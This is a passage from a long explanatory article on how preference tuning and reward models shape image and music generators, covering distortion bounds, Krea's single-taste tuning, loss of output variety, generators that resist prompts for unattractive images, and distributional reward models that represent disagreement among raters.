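when there are many options, even with unlimited raters. At s = 4 this is 2.07, so the best guarantee is slightly less than half of the achievable average. The proof uses a population whose votes are uninformative. Suppose 9.4% of people value one harsh picture at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the harsh picture at 0 and the others at 0.05. The harsh picture's average liking is 0.094, about twice that of any other. Yet every pair splits the vote evenly, because the few people who strongly prefer it exactly balance the many who slightly prefer something else. No method can identify the harsh picture from those votes.

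Standard preference tuning has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the original generator, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 4.3 at s = 4. DPO has the same distortion as tuning with a reward model, since the two are equivalent in this analysis.

With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with s because raters compare pictures that differ from those the generator can make. Suppose raters mostly compare a generator's soft and harsh pictures with a picture from a better generator. On a scale from 0 to 4, 90% of raters value the better generator's picture at 4, the soft one at 1 and the harsh one at 0. The other 10% value the harsh one at 4 and the other two at 0.

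The harsh picture wins 11.4% of its votes against the better generator's picture, and the soft one wins 9.3%, so a reward model fitted to these votes scores the harsh picture higher. The generator being tuned can't produce the better picture, only the other two, and with β at 0.1 it produces the harsh one 91% of the time. Yet the soft picture would have won 66% of the votes if raters had compared the two directly, and raters like it more than twice as much on average.

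Image datasets such as HPD v2 mix generators of different quality in this way. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can still occur when raters compare only the tuned generator's own outputs, as many developers now ask them to. Their results are worst cases for a single prompt, so they don't estimate how much users of any real generator have lost.

They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a single score. It looks for a policy that would win at least half the votes against any other policy within the permitted distance of the original generator. Its distortion equals the lower limit of 2.07 at s = 4, with or without the constraint. It would favour the soft picture in the last example and the vivid one in the sepia example.

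Even so, Nash learning wouldn't help the minority in the 60/40 example. Without a constraint keeping it close to the original generator, it would produce vivid pictures every time, because they win the majority of votes. Distortion doesn't include the minority's loss, because it compares a policy with the best single policy for everyone. In the compromise example, distortion is nearly 1 although almost nobody gets their favourite picture. Better vote-counting can correct errors about which picture has the highest average liking, but it can't remove the loss from giving everyone the same picture.

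### The most wanted painting and song

In the 1990s Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two Russian-born artists in New York, based a painting on the pooled tastes of 1,001 American adults. Komar and Melamid's *United States* describes the professional survey they used. The painting, America's "Most Wanted", is a landscape about the size of a dishwasher. In the survey, 49% of people preferred lakes, rivers or oceans, according to Image Object Text's *What would you choose?* (2012). The painting also includes a group of people and, as Blattman (2009) points out, George Washington.

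The painting went on show in Manhattan in 1994. The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand* recounts that one critic called it "so dull, so predictable". Komar and Melamid then made most and least wanted paintings for other countries, including China, Kenya, Iceland and Turkey. FAD Magazine's *Recipe for Popul(ar/ist) Art* reports that in ten countries, people's favourite colour was blue, followed by green, and that they liked realistic pictures with water, trees, people and animals.

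In 1997 the artists and the American composer Dave Soldier did the same with music. "The Most Wanted Song" is a pop duet built from features that most people in a poll liked. "The Most Unwanted Song" combines features they disliked, including bagpipes, cowboy music, a children's choir and an opera singer who raps.

The polls behind the paintings asked about features one at a time, and a person who likes lakes, blue and historical figures may not want them all in one picture. Few people may even like all the features separately. If 60% of people favour each of four features, and these preferences are unrelated, only 13% favour all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The painting's dullness may therefore come from assembling it feature by feature, or from the artists' sense of humour, so the paintings don't prove that art made for everyone pleases no one. In Rhizome's *The Most Wanted Paintings*,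 the curator Michael Govan calls the works the artists' "interpretation" of a survey.

A reward model avoids part of this problem because its raters judge whole pictures, so it can learn that two popular features clash. The LAION predictor is closer to the painters' method, since its linear model adds up separate numbers from CLIP. The resemblance is loose, though, because those numbers already describe combinations of visual features.

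The surveys also don't establish that people everywhere want the same picture. A correspondent on the Dia Center for the Arts website objected that a survey with fixed questions leaves no room for views its designers hadn't thought of. Komar and Melamid replied that they had expected Americans to differ in taste, and that their results contradicted this. The samples were also uneven. The Turkish poll covered 400 people in Istanbul, according to *Turkey's Most Wanted*, from the Dia Center for the Arts. Even with perfect samples, blue could be the most popular colour in every country while most people in each preferred another colour.

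### Krea's choice of a single taste

Krea, the company behind Krea 2, made a similar complaint about image generators in a 2025 post that Breunig quotes. It argued that pooled preferences suit goals with a right answer, such as legible text or correct anatomy, but that it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". Krea gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. It said a generator trained on either user's choices would excel at that user's style, while one trained on both would be "not biased enough to make either party happy".

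The worked examples suggest that this is only one of several possible outcomes. If the two tastes have equally many fans and no picture appeals to both, neither style scores higher, so tuning doesn't move the generator towards either, which matches Krea's description. With a 60/40 split, the majority gets almost exactly what it wants, and with a good compromise picture both sides may be fairly content. Users can also ask for a photograph or a drawing in the prompt, so the conflict matters most for things they rarely specify, such as lighting, skin texture and background blur.

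Krea deliberately tuned a generator to one taste. FLUX.1 Krea [dev], which it released with the German company Black Forest Labs in July 2025, was meant to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bright, shiny surfaces. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, Krea started from an early version of a Black Forest Labs model that had not yet been tuned towards a particular look, because heavily tuned models are hard to redirect. It then fine-tuned this model on images its staff had hand-picked to match their own standards, along with some outputs of an earlier Krea model.

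Krea then ran several rounds of preference tuning on its own data. The raters knew the model's weaknesses well and followed a clear artistic direction, instead of reporting what people in general might like. Krea found that fewer than a million examples were enough and that quality mattered most. It also concluded that overfitting a model to certain styles often works better than tuning it for everyone's taste.

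Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people preferred the result to earlier open models and rated it on par with the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. This is weak evidence that mixing tastes was the problem, because Krea changed the quality of the data and the expertise of the raters as well as the range of tastes. A fair test would compare the same base model tuned on equally careful data from raters with different tastes. The evaluation also measured the preferences of people in general, the kind of measure Krea had criticised, so the good result suggests that many people share Krea's taste.

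Krea's method selects one taste instead of aggregating several. In the compromise example, a generator tuned only to vivid pictures would give half of the users 2 and the other half -2, for an average of 0, well below the 1.5 they would get from the middling picture. A generator tuned to one taste therefore serves the people who share it better, but at the expense of everyone else, so serving people with many tastes takes many such generators.

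With one generator for vivid images and another for muted ones, everyone could get 2 if they found the right one. If more than one in eight ended up with the wrong generator, the average would fall below 1.5 and the compromise would be better. People can try several generators, but Breunig expects only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals to make the effort to customise a model.

Developers can now make another variant of a generator without retraining the whole model, by training a LoRA, a small add-on that shifts the generator towards a style. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* includes one made from five images in 100 training steps. Krea also publishes its own collection for Krea 2, with names such as "neondrip" and "darkbrush". But a LoRA of this kind captures a recognisable style, and a person's taste may span many styles. For example, someone may like quiet compositions in both photographs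 and drawings.

Krea no longer relies on a single chosen look. In their report on Krea 2, Lee and colleagues say that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, a claim that can be tested by measuring how similar the generators' outputs are. They trained Krea 2 on a wide range of styles and let users mix reference images. They also trained a language model to expand short prompts, and rewarded it for variety in the pictures. When they made that reward too small, the pictures quickly became less varied. But the final stage of tuning the generator still uses one general aesthetic reward, fitted to the choices of in-house raters, so a user who supplies no reference image gets a default shaped by those raters' pooled taste.

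## Does training on majority taste make outputs more alike?

Lee and colleagues complain that image generators have converged on a few default looks, which could mean several things. A tuned generator may return four nearly identical pictures for one prompt. It may draw a bright, tidy apartment for a user who asked for a gloomy, cluttered one. Or the pictures that people publish may grow more alike. These problems can occur separately. A generator that draws the same gloomy apartment every time follows the prompt but has little variety, and people with very flexible generators could still all make pictures of lighthouses at sunset.

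### Variety within one prompt

Researchers usually measure variety by generating several pictures from one prompt and averaging the distance between every pair, with identical pictures having a distance of zero. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses two such distances to detect what it calls diversity collapse. One comes from DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of how alike two pictures look.

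*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses DreamSim to compare two ways of tuning a generator. Flow-GRPO, a version of the method described earlier, scores a group of pictures for the same prompt against each other. The paper's own method adds a bonus for unusual pictures.

| Generator and reward model | Flow-GRPO | With the bonus | Smallest possible loss under Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
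| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 16% |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 12% |

Liu and colleagues don't list the untuned generators' distances, so the last column is an inference. They report that variety fell during training under both methods, but more slowly with the bonus. If that is true of all three pairings, the untuned generators produced at least as much variety as the middle column shows, and Flow-GRPO removed at least 12% to 16% of it. The usual penalty for moving away from the original generator might have preserved more variety, but Liu and colleagues left it out of Flow-GRPO because it slows the gains in quality.

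They explain the loss by sorting the possible pictures for a prompt into kinds, such as portraits from the front and from the side. During training, each kind's share of the outputs changes at this rate:

    change in share = share × (average reward of that kind - average reward of all outputs)

Suppose front views win 51% of raters' votes against side views. The Bradley–Terry gap between them is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If both start with equal shares of the outputs, the odds of a front view grow as exp(0.04 × t), where t is the amount of training. Front views make up 60% of outputs at t = 10 and 98% at t = 100. Without a penalty, longer training has the same effect as a smaller β in the tuned policy of the previous section.

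Training on majority taste can make outputs more alike even if all raters have the same taste. A reward model scores each picture by itself, so a generator gets no extra reward for making good pictures that differ from one another. If every rater slightly preferred front views, for example, side views would disappear. When raters disagree, the kind of picture that remains may be one that nearly half of them like less, or a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

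Preference tuning isn't the only thing that reduces variety. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) points to classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making outputs fit the prompt. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference between them. This also makes pictures more like each other, whether or not anyone has tuned the generator on preferences. Guidance can't easily explain the gaps in the table, because Liu and colleagues used one guidance setting for each generator, but it may well explain some of the sameness users notice in everyday use.

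There is a good demonstration of this in music, but no single figure for the loss of variety. Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, tuned a small piano music generator on the enjoyment score from Audiobox Aesthetics, which predicts listeners' average rating. After 200 rounds of tuning with a penalty, 14 listeners rated ten-second excerpts 1.22 points higher on a 1-to-10 scale than excerpts from the untuned version. The tuned pieces had fewer pauses, a wider range of notes and more contrast between loud and soft.

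Jonason and colleagues then ran 1,000 rounds without the penalty. The predicted enjoyment rose further, but variety fell sharply. They averaged the piano rolls (grids of pitch against time) of 1,000 pieces. Varied pieces would average to a blur, but these produced a clear pattern, which indicates that they shared notes at the same moments. Moderate tuning had made the music livelier, at least to 14 computer science researchers, and the loss of variety came from pushing the same score much harder.

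*MR-FlowDPO* (2025) reports a music generator's Fréchet audio distance, which compares the overall statistics of its output with those of reference recordings. The distance rose from 0.78 to 1.04 when the researchers tuned the generator on fit to the text, and to 1.99 when they added a reward for production quality. The tuned music had moved away from the reference recordings, but this doesn't show that it became less varied, because it may simply have sounded cleaner than they do.

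Video has the least evidence. *Diverse Video Generation* reviews several methods for tuning video generators on preferences and finds that none addressed output variety. Several of these methods are closely related to those used for images, so a similar loss of variety is plausible, but figures for images can't replace measurements on video.

### When prompts ask for different looks

A generator's default matters less if users can get something else by asking for it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 3,200 prompts that named a particular kind of face, artistic style, layout or tone, such as "black and white". They tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, on the HPSv2.1 reward model using four different methods. Higher numbers mean a wider range:

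| Version | Styles | Layouts | Tones | HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align (their own) | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the range of styles by three-quarters, and DanceGRPO reduced it by more than a quarter. Generators trained with either method produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people. These losses are much larger than the 12% to 16% above, but the two sets of numbers measure different things. Here the prompts asked for variety, so a narrow range means the generator didn't follow them.

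The last column helps explain why the methods differ. SRPO kept a wide range of styles but failed to raise the score it was meant to raise. The two versions with the highest scores had the narrowest range. D²-Align is the exception, with a higher score than the untuned generator and a slightly wider range on every measure. Chen and colleagues designed both that method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. Even so, their results suggest that tuning on preferences does not have to narrow the range, and that any loss depends on how developers tune a generator and how far they push the score.

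### When a prompt asks for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues studied a harder case, in which users want something that most people find unattractive. For each of 300 captions of everyday photographs, they randomly picked two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, colour or detail. They then had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for the bad version of each quality. Ten generators each produced one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten one.

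HPSv3 scored both pictures against the original caption. A large drop is a good sign here, because it means that the generator made an unattractive picture when the prompt called for one. These are the results for nine of the ten:

| Generator | Ordinary picture | Unattractive picture | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.24 | 9.07 | 3.17 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1-dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.89 | 12.78 | 1.11 |
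| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.08 | 7.71 | 4.37 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.48 | 4.44 | 4.04 |
| Playground 2.5 (tuned for looks) | 11.30 | 7.13 | 4.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.71 | 6.54 | 5.17 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.46 | 10.68 | 2.78 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | 11.48 | 6.55 | 4.93 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.09 | 2.74 | 9.35 |

DanceFlux hardly responded to the rewritten prompts. In about 64% of cases, a language model judged that DanceFlux's second picture fitted the rewritten prompt no better than the first.

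The two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium give the best evidence about the cause, because researchers trained both from the same base with the same reinforcement learning method, Flow-GRPO. Tuning on PickScore, a model of general preference, nearly halved the drop. Tuning on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, barely changed it. The difference must therefore come from the reward.

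The other comparisons are less clear. Playground's drop was slightly larger than that of its counterpart, Stable Diffusion XL, and its unattractive pictures scored higher mainly because all its pictures did, but the judge found that it met the rewritten prompts significantly less often. The PickScore version had a much smaller drop than its counterpart, but its success rate with the judge was not significantly lower (p = 0.57). The judge counted even a slight improvement in fit as a success, so these pictures apparently fit the request better without becoming very unattractive.

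Guo and colleagues also tested whether the reward models, given the rewritten prompt, would pick the picture made for it over the ordinary one. HPSv3 picked correctly 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. BLIP, a network that matches pictures to text and has had no preference training, picked correctly 97% of the time.

HPSv3 was not built from BLIP, so other differences between the two could explain part of that gap. Four other reward models allow a closer comparison because their developers started from BLIP or from CLIP, which scored 91%. After preference training, PickScore scored 85%, ImageReward 76%, MPS 71% and HPSv2.1 57%, all lower than both BLIP and CLIP.

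A language model supplied the correct answers for this test, which is a weakness. Its answers agreed well with people's on a sample (a kappa of 0.80), and a second language model, GPT-5-Chat, gave the same answers 85% of the time. Even if the first model was wrong on every pair where the two differed, and HPSv3 was right on all of those pairs, HPSv3's accuracy would be only 53%. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the judge's errors don't explain HPSv3's failure.

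### Sad faces and real paintings

The rewritten prompts change several things at once, so Guo and colleagues ran a narrower test on emotion. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. Given a prompt that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching picture 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

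The generators showed a similar bias. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, added one of four emotions to each, and used BLIP to score how clearly the face showed it. The score for anger fell from 0.51 with FLUX.1-dev to 0.27 with DanceFlux, while the score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61. A generator that ignored the emotion word and drew a pleasant face by default would produce the same figures, and the result would be the same for a user who wants a picture of grief.

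They then selected 2,928 photographs from the AVA photo-contest collection that broke conventional rules on purpose, for example with motion blur or extreme exposure. For each one, they generated a picture of the same subject without the unusual style. HPSv3 scored the generated picture 5.90 points higher on average, even though the prompt described the style of the photograph. Some of that gap may arise because HPSv3 scores generated pictures higher than photographs in general.

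The reward model HPSv3 gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, which would have ranked tenth out of twelve on its own leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23, while polished generated images can reach 10 to 15. Similarly, Jonason and colleagues found that their tuned generator often outscored recordings by pianists such as Keith Jarrett on Audiobox Aesthetics, and took this as a sign of the scorer's limits.

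The painting result is hard to interpret. The leaderboard's prompts differ from the captions that Guo and colleagues wrote for the paintings, so the ranking is only approximate. HPSv3 also predicts what its raters would choose, and many of them may prefer a glossy digital picture to an old canvas. If they do, the prediction is accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of artistic worth.

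### What the prompt test says about majority taste

None of these experiments measures disagreement among raters. A user who types "muddy colours" has said what she wants, and people who hate muddy colours could still agree that a muddy picture fits the prompt. The failure comes from combining fit and general appeal in one score and giving appeal so much weight that it can outweigh fit, so the generator falls back on majority taste. This could happen even if everyone had the same taste, if people sometimes needed an ugly picture for a poster or a joke.

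The prompts are also unusual. A language model combined several flaws from a list, and few people ask for poor lighting, missing detail and clashing colours together. The test shows how strongly a generator resists such requests, but doesn't measure how often users encounter that resistance.

Nano Banana shows that a generator can make attractive pictures by default and still follow unusual requests. Its ordinary pictures score about as high as those of FLUX.1-dev, but its score drops three times as far when the prompt asks for something unattractive. Guo and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT-Image can do the same. Both systems are closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies found a better way to use preference data or relied on it less. The open generators that failed the test date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may do better.

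FLUX.1 Krea had the largest drop of the four FLUX generators in the study, although Krea had tuned it on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reason is either Krea's deliberate choice of a single taste or the untuned model it started from, but they can't tell which from their data.

### Is culture as a whole becoming more uniform?

Guo and colleagues worry about "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to what generators do well. They don't test this, which would require evidence about what people make over time. Most of the available studies were also not designed to isolate the effect of preference tuning.

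*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes the most widely reported experiment, which involved no people. It connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The loop ran 700 times for 100 rounds each, with 100 very different starting prompts and seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

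The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, with motifs such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. They call the results "visual elevator music". Their claim that all runs reached nearly identical pictures is too strong, since one of the 12 groups contains both landscapes and animals. The number of groups also depends on the analysis, as the same method found more groups when they analyzed each randomness setting separately. But the loops clearly lost most of their initial variety.

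Preference tuning doesn't seem to be the main reason outputs become more alike. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four describing models. One generator, playground-v2-aesthetic, was tuned for looks. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator for 0.2%, indistinguishable from zero. These figures measure only how fast the loops drift, so a tuned generator could still steer them towards different or fewer motifs.

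In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze attributes the convergence mostly to the training images, which have in common "what we take pictures of". This is plausible but untested, since the researchers didn't vary the training data. The short descriptions probably contribute too, because each one leaves out most of the picture and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is common. Hintze and colleagues point out that stories drift towards the familiar in a similar way when people retell them from memory in a chain.

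Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, found a milder version of this pattern among people. They analysed 130,882 images from Artbreeder, a website whose daily "remix parties" let users build on each other's AI-assisted pictures, starting from a single image. During a party, the pictures became less novel and each remix changed less. People passing drawings around might do the same without AI, so we can't attribute the pattern to the generator alone.

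Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee of Boston University studied artists on an art-sharing site before and after they adopted image generators, and compared them with artists who did not. Their paper, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), reports that the average novelty of the works' subject matter declined over time, while the novelty of the most original works' subjects increased.

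Higher output alone can produce both results. Suppose an artist goes from 10 pictures a month to 30, and the novelty of her pictures follows a bell curve. The most novel of 10 pictures is on average 1.54 standard deviations above her mean, and the most novel of 30 is 2.04 above it. If her mean falls by 0.3 standard deviations, her most novel picture of the month is still on average about 0.2 standard deviations more novel than before.

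A follow-up study by Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, supports this explanation. The researchers followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023. They represented the subjects of artworks as points in a mathematical space and counted the works at its outer edge, which differed most from the rest. AI users produced more of these works in total, but the works made up a smaller share of their output, and the researchers found no benefit of AI beyond the higher output. Novelty also became less concentrated among AI users. Their top 10% of contributors made nearly 35% of the outermost works before image generators appeared and about 23% by the end of 2023. Among other artists, the top 10%'s share stayed above 30%.

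The typical AI-assisted work became more ordinary, but the total range of subjects grew. The range began to grow after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open generator that users could modify for niche subjects, not after the first version of Midjourney. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the growth came from users' freedom to customise the generator.

These results provide little evidence about preference tuning. The data end in 2023, before developers had released most of the tuned generators in this section's tests. The follow-up also compares descriptions of subjects, to exclude the effects of particular generators on how pictures look. But a general aesthetic reward is most likely to standardise lighting, colour and finish, which could be the same in pictures of very different subjects. To find out whether tuning narrows visual culture, researchers would need to compare the style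 of published pictures before and after a popular generator was tuned, while its users and their subjects stayed much the same.

### Keeping variety during training

The simplest ways to keep outputs varied are to tune less or to strengthen the penalty for departing from the original generator, though both make the gains in quality smaller. Combining reward models is less reliable. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2.1, the range of styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133 under Flow-GRPO but fell from 0.130 to 0.108 under DanceGRPO.

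Liu and colleagues reward variety directly. They group the pictures for one prompt by how similar they look, and add a bonus that is larger for smaller groups:

    bonus = √(pictures for the prompt / pictures in the group)

If 15 of 16 pictures show an elephant from the front and one shows it from the side, the side view gets a bonus of 4 and each front view gets 1.03. The total reward includes 0.7 times the bonus, so training can preserve a rare view even if the reward model scores it slightly lower. Liu and colleagues also found that about 66% of the change in variety comes from the first third of the steps that turn noise into a picture. The standard penalty is weakest in those steps, so they replaced it with one that acts strongly at the start and then stops.

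D²-Align corrects the reward model instead. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 overrated glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the inflated scores. They trained a small adjustment to how the reward model represents prompts, which lowers these scores more systematically. The 2026 survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes a narrower fix for pictures of several people, where a generator may repeat the same face. This fix raised the share of unique faces from below 50% to 98.6%.

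Lee and colleagues try to protect variety from the start, and they use quality scores only to remove the worst training images. They argue that even an undesirable image is useful if its caption is accurate, because the generator learns what the description means and users can then steer away from it. They also exclude AI-generated images from this stage because they found that even a small proportion biases the outputs. Finally, they sample from clusters of similar images in a way that preserves rare visual ideas.

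Variety can also be lost when a prompt is rewritten, before the generator makes an image. Krea 2's prompt expander could get high rewards by adding the same safe style to every request, so it needed the variety reward mentioned in the previous section. That reward uses an image network called DINOv3 to measure visual differences among pictures made from one short prompt. Lee and colleagues kept it active throughout training after seeing variety collapse when the reward became too small. They don't report how much variety was lost, but their experience suggests that some of the sameness in a commercial service may come from rewritten prompts, even if the generator can produce much more varied images.

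A diversity reward of this kind counts any visible difference, whether or not anybody wants it. A generator could earn it by changing the camera angle every time and still never produce the muted colours that 40% of its users prefer. A developer who wants to favour the differences that matter to people needs a reward model that predicts how different raters would react to the same picture.

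## How can a reward model represent disagreement instead of averaging it?

Suppose every rater gives one picture a 5, while half of them give a second picture a 1 and the other half give it a 9. Both pictures average 5, so a reward model that predicts only the average can't tell them apart, even though half of the users would love the second and nobody would love the first. A developer who knew about the split could show the second picture beside an alternative, or ask users a question before choosing.

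Distributional reward models keep some of the information about disagreement that averaging discards. The simplest predict how many raters will give each score. Others predict how much the scores will vary, and a few also learn which raters tend to agree.

### Predicting the share of raters at each score

Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, trained a network on AVA, the collection of contest photographs with about 200 votes each. The network is now of historical interest, but it shows the basic method clearly. For each photograph it outputs ten shares that add up to one, for the scores from 1 to 10. Training minimises the "earth mover's distance" between the predicted and actual shares:

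    loss = √(average over k = 1 to 10 of
             (predicted share scoring k or less - actual share scoring k or less)²)

The name refers to the work of moving one heap of earth into the shape of another, so predictions close to the actual ratings are penalized less than distant ones. If everyone gives a photograph a 9, the penalty is 0.32 for predicting all 8s and 0.89 for predicting all 1s. For the divided picture above, the penalty is 0.45 for predicting all 5s and 0.22 for predicting an even split between 2 and 8.

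Talebi and Milanfar used the histogram mostly because it made their predictions of the average more accurate, and they ranked photographs by the average alone. The method needs many ratings of each picture, which most preference datasets lack.

A histogram also leaves out who gave which score, so it can't show whether two pictures appeal to the same people. Suppose two pictures each split raters evenly between 1 and 9. If the same people like both, showing both still leaves half of the users with nothing they like. If each picture appeals to a different half, showing both gives every user one they like.

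### Predicting an average and a spread

Pairwise preferences contain no scores to count, so developers have to infer the spread from people's choices. HPSv3 gives each picture a bell curve with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. Ma and colleagues then average the Bradley–Terry formula over all the scores that the two curves allow:

    P(A preferred to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))),
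                          with r_A drawn from A's curve and r_B from B's
    loss = -log(probability of the choice the rater made)

If A's average is 2 points higher and there is no spread, the model predicts that A wins 88% of votes. If both curves have a σ of 2, it predicts about 73%. The wider curves reduce the penalty for a vote against A from 2.1 to 1.3 and raise the penalty for a vote in its favour from 0.13 to 0.32. Training therefore tends to widen the curves for pictures whose votes often contradict the averages.

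Siththaranjan and colleagues call their approach distributional preference learning. One version also uses bell curves, but assumes that once the two scores are drawn, the higher one always wins:

    P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice.

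A bell curve can't describe two camps. For the picture with ratings of 1 and 9, the matching curve has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. It places about 20% of raters between 4 and 6, where there are none. The other version of distributional preference learning replaces the curve with probabilities for a fixed list of scores, so it can have two peaks:

    P(A preferred to B) = P(A's score is higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

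Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, also drop the fixed list. They use the technique behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to a known rating, and a network learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error. To score a new output, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a rating. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 ratings, which can form a distribution of any shape.

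These models differ in what the spread is for. Ma and colleagues added it to absorb raters' uncertainty and mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues want it to capture "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the model's input, such as who is judging. They summarise the amount of hidden context in a dataset as follows:

    r² = variance of predicted averages / (variance of predicted averages + average predicted variance)

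A lower r² means more hidden context. With bell curves, r² was 0.89 for votes on how helpful a chatbot's answers were and 0.77 for votes on how harmless they were. Mixing the two sets without marking which was which lowered it to 0.53, as expected. But with a fixed list of scores instead of bell curves, r² for the same helpfulness votes was only 0.63. Changing the model alone therefore raised the estimate of hidden variation from 11% to 37%. The measure is useful for comparing datasets under one model, but it doesn't establish how much people disagree.

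### What a spread leaves out

A wide spread of ratings, like a low agreement rate, can come from taste or error, and a reward model that isn't given the raters' identities can't separate the two. *MR-IQA* (2026), which examines several image-quality rating datasets, adds that the spread reflects each dataset's procedure, how its makers rescaled the scores, and possibly how hard the pictures are to judge.

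Some reward models estimate a different kind of uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a framework for models that put upper and lower bounds on an assumed true reward. More data should narrow these bounds, but disagreement between people remains however many of them vote. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) uses predicted variance as a sign that an image reward model may have ranked a pair wrongly. Keeping only the lowest-variance half of the pairs raised accuracy from 79.4% to 90.1%, though the model had already seen these pairs in training. A developer who sees high variance can't tell whether people disagree about the picture or the model has learned it badly.

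Pairwise votes also can't determine the size of the spread. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for bell-curve models like the one that uses Φ. If every average and every standard deviation doubles, the fraction inside Φ stays the same, so the predicted votes don't change. The researchers solve this by collecting two yes-or-no answers about each output, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

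Suppose these thresholds are 3 and 7. If 84% of raters place a picture above 3 and 16% place it above 7, its average is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is 4.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on text, where it improved accuracy on four datasets. However, the yes-or-no answers came from another reward model or a language-model judge, which based them on one score for each output. Such answers can help a reward model rank outputs, but they contain no information about how people disagree.

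The bell-curve formulas also draw the scores of the two pictures independently, although one person's reactions to similar pictures are correlated. Suppose half of the raters give two vivid pictures a 9 and an 8, while the other half give them a 3 and a 2. Every rater prefers the first picture. The formulas can fit this unanimous vote only if the spreads are small compared with the gap between the averages, so both pictures look uncontroversial. Comparisons with muted pictures would correct this, but a dataset may contain few of them.

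Some reward models with "distributional" in their name are trained on data from which disagreement has already been removed. In *Aligning Human Sense*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 8,799 generated videos, each rated by four people. They kept the original scores when the four ratings nearly matched, and rescored the remaining videos with a model trained on the high-agreement ones. Their reward model predicts a distribution, but its training target for each video is a single point, so the best possible prediction has no spread.

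### Learning which raters agree

A model needs several votes from each rater to learn who likes what. If raters were firmly split over vivid pictures, ten votes per person would show that some people nearly always choose them and others hardly ever do.

A mixture model assumes that raters fall into a few groups, each with its own reward model. The groups' members aren't known in advance, so *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits the model by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best explains their votes. The second refits each reward model to its group's votes, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that a group must lose at least a certain amount when a generator is tuned on one pooled reward, and that this minimum rises as the group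 becomes smaller or its preferences become more distinctive.

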